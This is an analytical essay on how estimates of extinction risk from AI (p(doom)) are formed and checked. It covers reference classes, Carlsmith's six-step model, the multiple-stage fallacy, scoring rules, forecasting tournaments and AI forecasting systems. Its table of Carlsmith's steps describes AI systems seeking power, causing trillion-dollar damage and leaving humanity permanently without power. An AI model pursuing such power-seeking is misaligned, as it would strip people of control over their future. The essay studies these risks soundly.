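### Rewriting a loose estimate

Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who once refused to give an interviewer his p(doom), has since put the chance that AI "could lead to human extinction" at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. As reported, the estimate names the event but gives only a minimum probability and no deadline. The phrase "could lead to" also leaves some doubt about whether the 10% is the chance of extinction or the chance that extinction is possible.

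A forecaster could operationalise it like this:

> I estimate an X% probability that fewer than 5,000 humans will be alive on 1 January 2101 and that AI systems, or people using them, will have been the main cause. My estimate takes into account other experts' opinions and any laws or pauses that I expect.

The threshold of 5,000 comes from the 2022 tournament, whose organisers used it to define extinction. The deadline is arbitrary. Only Nanda could supply the X, because readers can't tell what period a vague estimate like his 10% covers. If he meant that AI might kill everyone in the next ten years, his figure for 2100 should be at least 10%. If he meant at any time in the future, it could be much lower.

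The forecast leaves "the main cause" undefined, so people would have to judge whether AI was the main cause if, say, two countries destroyed each other in a nuclear war over factories that make AI chips. It is also unclear whether people who had merged with machines would count as humans. And the forecast would be false if AI had taken control by 2100 but everyone died in 2105.

More definitions would help, but people can interpret even a careful definition differently. In the study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, the researchers defined powerful AI as systems that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group gave an 88% chance that such systems would exist by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. Karger suspects that the two groups nevertheless imagined systems of very different ability.

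The more exact version also leaves out an outcome that many people fear, in which AI has permanently taken control but eight billion people live comfortably. That outcome would not meet the 10% death threshold in the panel's surveys either. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* begins its list of challenges with "rigor-relevance trade-offs", and this is one of them. Deaths are much easier to count than lost potential, so forecasters who want clear questions tend to ask about deaths.

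### Ambiguity in words

Defenders of numbers can reply that these are reasons to ask better questions, not to stop giving probabilities. King largely agrees. He wants people to drop the term p(doom), but advises that when they talk to someone who understands probability, they describe the exact class of events they mean. With everyone else, he would use ordinary language such as "It's risky".

Ordinary language leaves the same things open. If Alice had said "we're probably doomed" and Bob had said "we'll probably be fine", they would have misunderstood each other in the same way, and they would also have had to guess what "probably" meant. Readers of Christiano's warning had to guess how large a "meaningful" risk is and how long "the very near term" lasts. But he named an event, irreversible loss of control, so his sentence is clearer in that respect than a bare p(doom) of 20%. People can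 define the event with or without giving a number, and defining it would have been enough to reveal Alice and Bob's misunderstanding.

Surveys that offer words as answers are no easier to compare. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 US adults YouGov polled in October 2025 thought AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. The college graduates surveyed in 2022 had put extinction by AI at 2% or at 1 in 30 million, depending on the answer format. The people, the year and the deadline all differed, so the three results don't contradict one another. Yet a campaigner could use the YouGov poll to argue that most of the public expects a catastrophe, and an opponent could use the "1 in X" answers to argue that the public thinks it practically impossible.

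Defining the question more clearly would not have prevented the drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million, because extinction by 2100 was already a fairly clear event. Critics of numbers can argue that the graduates believed only that extinction by AI was "very unlikely", and that saying so would have been more honest than giving either figure, since the words fit both. That is probably right for many people who have never thought about the subject. But someone who reads "very unlikely" still has to decide whether it means 160 million expected deaths or 270, and the researchers had to ask for numbers to discover that the graduates could not tell them.

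## Whether past events or theory can support an estimate

A forecaster who has defined the event exactly still needs a reason to write 5% instead of 0.005%. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither past cases nor a tested theory can supply such a reason when the event is extinction by AI.

### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn explained in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, that past cases can be hard to count because one person can belong to several groups with different frequencies. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Judging by the first frequency, he should stay at home, but judging by the second, he should go, and the figures don't show which to use.

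Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as frequency, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Smith belongs to the class of English people with tuberculosis who have moved to Madeira, but there may be too few of them for reliable statistics. A doctor could also add Smith's age, job and medical history until the class contained only Smith. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference-class problem.

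People who quote a p(doom) are reporting a credence, or subjective probability. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the reference class problem affect every major interpretation of probability, including the subjective one. Accounts that require only that a person's credences be consistent with one another avoid the problem, but they permit a credence in extinction of 99% as readily as one of 0.001%. Hájek also objects that such accounts don't explain why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling probabilities credences leaves open which facts about the world should constrain them.

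Hájek thinks part of the puzzle disappears if every probability is conditional. Smith then has one chance of benefiting from Madeira given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis. The two don't conflict, but he still has to decide which one to act on.

If Hájek is right, critics can't dismiss a forecast about AI just because it has no uniquely correct reference class, since the same is true of a car insurer's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and call the difference between the two "a matter of degree, not kind". An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, but it would still be accurate enough to run a business. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases are so unlike extinction by AI that they provide almost no guidance for forecasting it.

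### A Greek exit from the euro

In 2015 Greece came close to leaving the euro, which no country had ever done. Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, as a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or as a forced conversion of a currency. They could look up how often each of these happens, check how closely the frequencies agree, and adjust for what was unusual about Greece. He thinks such reference classes would have helped even with the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

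People have suggested basing estimates of existential risk from AI on the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

Rough calculations from different reference classes can give very different estimates. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, its chance of extinction is about 1 in 10,000 per century. Another class is transformations of the economy. It has two cases, farming and industry, and neither ended humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. This gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or a 1 in 4 chance of disaster in the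 next transformation, which is 2,500 times the first estimate. Neither estimate is convincing, because other mammals didn't invent new technologies and two cases are very little evidence.

The comparison with chimpanzees does concern control. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and many people attribute this to human intelligence, so AI systems more intelligent than humans might control us in the same way. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will design and train AI systems. The comparison gives people a reason to be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves, but nobody can derive a percentage from it.

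Tetlock's argument therefore works for many unprecedented events, but it doesn't help much with existential catastrophe. A forecaster can use past cases to question an extreme estimate but has to rely on something else to choose between 1% and 20%.

### Asteroids and terrorist attacks

Scientists can make a well-founded estimate of the risk of an asteroid disaster, even one that would be unprecedented. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Because the same physical laws apply to asteroids of every size, scientists can extend this relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed. They can separately estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe.

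Even so, the result covers only part of the risk. In a reply to a review of ten estimation methods by Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, Seth Baum, in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, separates two probabilities:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severe enough, if the event happens)

Suppose nuclear war had a 20% chance of happening this century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would then imply that 1 in 200 such wars would destroy humanity's potential. Estimating the chance of war requires quite different research from estimating how survivors would cope. Aird, commenting on Baum's paper, adds that nobody knows exactly how severe a disaster must be to make recovery impossible.

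Even for asteroids, the second factor involves human behaviour. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that scientists can estimate how often an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs will be on course for Earth, but they have no reliable data on whether people could deflect it.

titotal also shows what can go wrong when someone extends a trend without physics to support it. Researchers had compiled a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks were rarer according to a regular pattern known as a power law. titotal extended the line to an attack that kills everyone, and got a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. The data covered about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the line had to continue for another seven. A slight downward curve could make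 the answer 1,000 times lower. The exponent of the power law, which sets the slope of the line, had also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven powers of ten, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. titotal advises readers not to take the 3 in a billion very seriously.

A similar count of deaths caused by AI would be even less useful. There have been far fewer such deaths, and they involved existing systems, while people who fear extinction mostly worry about future ones.

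Researchers have tried to find theories that could replace the missing data. Some estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than those behind asteroid models. Such estimates also leave out whether people would lose control of the AI. Other researchers have tried to prove that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Even a sound theorem would show only how agents behave under certain assumptions. A forecaster would still have to estimate how likely companies are to build such agents and how likely the agents are to succeed in gaining power.

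Baum found that the easier a method is to use, the poorer its results tend to be. Giving an off-the-cuff p(doom) is about as easy as a method can be. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted Baum's finding but thought that researchers could easily make their methods both more rigorous and easier to use.

### Carlsmith's six steps

A more demanding approach is to divide the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Carlsmith did this for AI when he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The table shows what he thought would have to happen by 2070.

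| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
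| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put step 3 at only 40%, partly because he expected tests to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone released them, and expected regulation and liability to discourage companies from taking chances. For step 5, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the defeat of humanity. But he thought the situation would look dire if AI systems had already done that much damage.

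He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, though the report still gives the old figures for the steps.

The calculation makes it easier to see how new evidence should affect the total. Someone who now regards step 1 as certain can replace 65% with 100% and get a total of 7.9%, unless the same evidence also changes the later steps. But all six factors are Carlsmith's credences, so their product doesn't come from a tested theory.

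The total is also sensitive to modest changes in the probabilities. Raising each of the first five by 10 percentage points makes the total 12%, and lowering each by 10 points makes it 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability for step 3 should be 30%, 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, the total varied from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

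Other readers supplied their own numbers. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, and then about 4% on reflection. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI used a version that Carlsmith had shortened to three steps. Carlsmith gave these steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The argument's structure therefore allows almost any conclusion.

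### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, because multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce a small number. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this problem with a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination for president and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote his essay, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump went on to win it.

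Yudkowsky identifies three errors that people make when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for the success of earlier ones. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities such as 50% or 80%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Ten stages at 80% each, for example, give an overall probability of about 11%.

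Even people who know about the first error can easily make it. If the marbles in a bag are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely, the chance of drawing ten blue marbles in a row is one third, because the first blue marble shows that the rest are blue. Multiplying by one third for each draw would wrongly give about 1 in 59,000. Similarly, if AI systems did $1 trillion of damage despite years of warnings, that would be evidence that governments and companies respond badly to warnings. This evidence should raise the probability of step 5, but it's hard to know by how much before the damage has happened.

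Carlsmith discusses these biases in his report. He tried the shorter version partly to check for them, though he admits that he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also accepts that his total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. But he points out that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong.

Jeff Kaufman defends the method. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death will one day live again an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman argues that someone facing a large, uncertain question has little evidence to use, and that listing the steps makes them think each one through. In his estimate, he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and thought there was only one likely route to success. He wanted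 to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. This is reasonable, since one failed forecast about Trump doesn't show that multiplying the probabilities of steps usually fails.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing many ways a risk could happen can also make it look too large. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. If each really has a 1% chance, it is under 10%. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspects that Carlsmith's framing lowers people's estimates. He would ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took four achievements with a 70% chance each, the chance of managing all four would be only 24%.

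Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can make estimates of risk too high or too low. titotal imagines a man who knows little about supervolcanoes and gives a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The same reluctance would make his estimate too low if he calculated a risk by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps that were each nearly certain.

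### Averages and skewed estimates

Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that a single overall probability also hides how unevenly the possibilities are spread. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. The questions assumed that someone builds human-level AI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe.

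Bates then used the range of answers at each step to generate many artificial forecasts. About a third of them put the risk below 1%, while 7.6% put it above 35%. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and gave 1.6% as his best single estimate.

A simple example shows where the skew comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. There are eight possible combinations:

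| Number of steps with a 90% chance | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, but the risk is below 1% in half the combinations, because one or two unlikely steps make the product small. One high-risk combination accounts for nearly three quarters of the average.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives much less weight to the few very high estimates than an ordinary average does. In the example, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of about 3%. But someone who faced the eight combinations many times would see a catastrophe 12.5% of the time, and would lose money by betting as if the figure were 3%. The ordinary average of Bates's artificial forecasts is about 9.65%, which is still well below 18.7%, so the choice of average explains only part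 of the gap.

Forecasters have good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds when they combine several people's opinions about the same question. Bates says he prefers it only weakly, and that the spread matters more to him than any average. He would spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, for example by studying how likely it is that making AI safe will be easy. He doesn't consider even 1.6% negligible. If a doctor told him that donating bone marrow to save a stranger carried a 1.6% chance of killing him, he would think very hard before agreeing.

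The spread depends, though, on which facts the forecaster treats as fixed. A 10% risk could consist of equal chances of a 1% risk and a 19% risk, or of a 10% chance that disaster is almost certain and a 90% chance that it is almost impossible. Humanity probably lives in a low-risk world in the second case, but this is much less clear in the first. Bates's spread comes from disagreement among 42 volunteers, which may be a poor guide to what is uncertain about AI.

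### When the model is wrong

Every calculation of this kind also assumes that the model is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that forecasters must allow for errors in their own assessments, and that these errors often matter most for unlikely but very damaging events. The full calculation is:

Total risk = P(model right) × risk if right + P(model wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose a model of asteroid impacts gives a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The possible error then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the model's figure.

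The effect is smaller for larger estimates, but still important. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's six steps misdescribe how AI will develop. The total risk is 4.3% if the risk in that case would be 1%, and 14% if it would be 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. They conclude that forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice are always guessing. That is too sweeping, because some guesses can change an estimate much more than others. Doubts about the asteroid model would not justify raising that risk to 10%, since observations of past impacts rule out a danger so large, but no comparable observations limit how far Carlsmith's estimate could be from the truth.

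A forecaster could instead look at how often similar models have failed. Silver's six stages would count as a failure, and so would any calculation that gave a high probability to a disaster that did not happen. But the forecaster would first have to decide which models resemble Carlsmith's, which raises the reference-class problem again.

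## Whether a forecaster's accuracy can be checked

A forecaster without a suitable set of past cases or a tested theory can still cite a good record as a reason to be trusted, but extinction forecasts can't provide that record. Harford summarizes Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions as making the forecast specific, setting a deadline and waiting, and calls the last step "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Anyone alive to check the forecasts will find that extinction did not happen, so the lowest probability will always score best, whether or not it was the most reasonable.

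A forecaster's record therefore has to come from other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that accuracy on those questions carries over. They imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They argue that nobody would become more worried about aliens, because predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing. They also argue that even a long record on relevant questions could not show whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

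### Telling 1% from one in a million

Suppose forecaster A puts the probability of extinction by AI at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better track record. That record may only show that A is slightly better on everyday questions, and A could still be overstating rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

Scoring rules penalize such exaggeration lightly. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If an event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.01 for a forecast of 1% and 0.0001 for a forecast of 0.01%. The difference is tiny compared with the penalties on ordinary questions, where a forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.69 whatever happens.

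Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, forecasting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

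Those numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events, so most of the gap between their scores comes from which events each happened to get. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out what happens if both forecast the same events, but the calculation is short.

It needs two quantities. One is *d*, F's average advantage per question. The other is *s*, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores, which measures how much luck moves the gap from question to question. F has a 95% chance of finishing ahead when the number of questions is about

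N = (1.645 × *s* / *d*)²

With the logarithmic score, F's average advantage is about 0.0025 on events whose true probability is below 1%. Only one event in 100 is this unlikely, so *d*, the average advantage over all questions, is about 0.000025.

- If F and G answer different questions, *s* is about 0.7, and N = (1.645 × 0.7 / 0.000025)², or about 2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor get a hundred million because they leave out constant factors.
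- If they answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99 questions in 100, and the luck on those cancels exactly. That leaves an *s* of about 0.005, so N = (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)², or about 110,000.
- If they answer the same questions and every true probability is below 1%, *d* rises to 0.0025 and *s* to 0.05. N is then (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)², or about 1,100.

The same method works for the Brier score, which turns out to be no worse than the logarithmic score once the questions match.

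| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different for F and G, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same for both | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same for both, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last two rows slightly underestimate the number of forecasts needed, because the formula assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which is less accurate when only about five of 1,100 such unlikely events would happen. Even so, the number needed has fallen from a trillion to roughly 1,000.

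A and B would be even easier to tell apart. If they forecast 300 unrelated events, with A giving each a 1% chance and B one in a million, A should expect about three to happen. If A is right, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so that result would be strong evidence against A.

We can detect whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks, but only with hundreds or thousands of questions about unlikely events that don't all depend on the same cause. Human tournaments have not been that large. The Good Judgment Project's data covered 380 questions, most of them about events that were not especially rare. And a forecaster who passed the test on volcanoes and coups could still be wrong about AI.

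Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules may push estimates of rare events upwards. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, so a forecaster unsure of the probability has reason to lean towards the high end. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% does best by stating the average, 0.37%, well above the middle value. But 0.37% of the payout is also the fair price for a bet on the event, so in this case the forecaster does best by summarising their uncertainty honestly.

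### The 2022 tournament three years on

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was partly designed to find out whether people who forecast the near future well agree about the distant future. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) describes the results.

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI models also scored higher on three written tests than most participants expected.

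| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These figures are only limited evidence for trusting the experts, who were also the more worried group, because the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about carbon capture.

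Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy but still didn't beat the trend rule.

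The most important result for p(doom) is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The best short-range forecasters' estimates of extinction risk were spread across the same range as everyone else's, so readers can't settle on an estimate by adopting the view of the most accurate forecasters. Hickman had suggested trusting people less about the long term if they are repeatedly wrong about the short term, but so far that advice doesn't favour either side.

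A link between forecasters' accuracy and their long-range views may still emerge. There were only 38 questions, several of them measured the same surge in AI progress, and participants differed too little in accuracy for anyone to rank them with confidence, so the results could have missed a real link. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

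### Who foresaw the speed of AI progress

Later forecasts of AI have also mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did so by less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd reckons that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

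The largest miss was in mathematics. The median guess of more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was that AI would not solve a problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list of famous open questions until about 2054. AI appeared to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote in October. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

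Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd himself may have been too optimistic about AI companies' revenue.

His scoring is less systematic than a tournament's. He chose which forecasts to revisit, and some of his own were loose remarks about the direction of the trend. The misses also overlap heavily. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving at its faster recent rate would have been right about mathematics, programming and the length of tasks AI can finish, all for the same reason, so five such successes are closer to one independent success than to five.

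Still, the errors matter for estimates of existential risk. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should now raise it. The results give no reason to change a low estimate made by someone who already expected rapid progress, because they don't show how dangerous very capable AI would be.

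A forecaster who predicts the technology well may still fail to predict what people do with it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose p(doom) is 70%. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024, but his forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo thinks that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that the methods that worked for the technology can't simply be transferred to them. If Nardo is right, the best forecasting records in the field are about the technology, which is becoming a less decisive part of the problem.

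### Scoring forecasters against one another

When the outcome will never be known, organisers can grade forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters, a method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Organisers recruit people with strong records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and reason well, the best way to predict its median is to look for the true answer.

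People rewarded for agreeing could also agree on an answer that took little thought. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three win a prize if they give the same answer. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have all settled on one of these, none of them gains by changing their own answer. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone will, they can settle only on 500 million, provided that everyone who does the modelling reaches the same answer.

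Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that could later be settled. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against outcomes, or to neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody can observe these effects directly, because each policy is either adopted or not. The teams converged on a ranking that the researchers think holds up well in hindsight.

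A weakness of this method is that someone who has read a revealing article in an obscure language scores better by ignoring it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will probably find the article anyway. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

That reply works for facts but not for unpopular judgements. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons for putting extinction by AI at 10% but expects the other team to settle on 1%. Under this scoring, the forecaster has to write 1% to win the prize, even if the other team is wrong.

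Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring works for questions like those about Covid-19. For AI, they doubt that more effort brings people closer to the truth, because there is so little evidence that could change anyone's mind. They also point out that the XPT, which used reciprocal scoring, has published its medians, so future participants can predict one another by adjusting those numbers slightly, without thinking about AI. The XPT's results support their doubt about effort, since participants worked on the questions for months and their forecasts barely converged. The stable solution in Anna's case depends on hard work leading everyone to the same answer.

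### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters could remove one practical obstacle, since they can answer thousands of questions without tiring. They have also become more accurate. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question, those based on regularly updated data such as share prices and those taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the second type, which often needs judgement about one-off events.

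The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical method it uses to account for the time since then becomes less reliable as more time passes. It also notes that the margins of error overlap, so the results are better evidence that AI and superforecasters are equally accurate than that AI is ahead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* went further. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are specific. The humans in the comparison worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally rely on discussion and updating. Some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, could be answered largely from databases. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown,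 which suggests that it copied them.

Later evidence has strengthened the case that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on the site Metaculus scored higher than the bots in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025. But Robert de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the site's summer competition. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with a company that builds them.

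The Forecasting Research Institute has used such systems to forecast catastrophes in its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project Harford described. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at its launch in September were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with its reasons. The main question is whether AI will be the proximate cause of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people. The table compares the first results with the answers the institute's panel of human experts gave to a similar question in May and June.

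| AI-caused catastrophe by | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The other two forecasts must therefore have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was much more optimistic than the rest. Harford gave the figure for 2050 as less than 5%. The forecasts are rerun weekly, which may explain the difference. If so, the headline number changed noticeably within weeks.

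The Forecasting Research Institute says that AI models' success on ForecastBench gives "some basis for believing" that AI forecasting may now be the best available. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) calls the approach a supplement to asking people, and AIRO's forecasts of how policies would change the risk are preliminary. A larger problem is that systems can join the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after submission, so a high rank shows skill at forecasting weeks or months ahead but can't show skill at forecasting 2050.

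Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who have thought separately. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances". The median was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the researchers who had answered the same question, the equivalent range was 0 to 70%.

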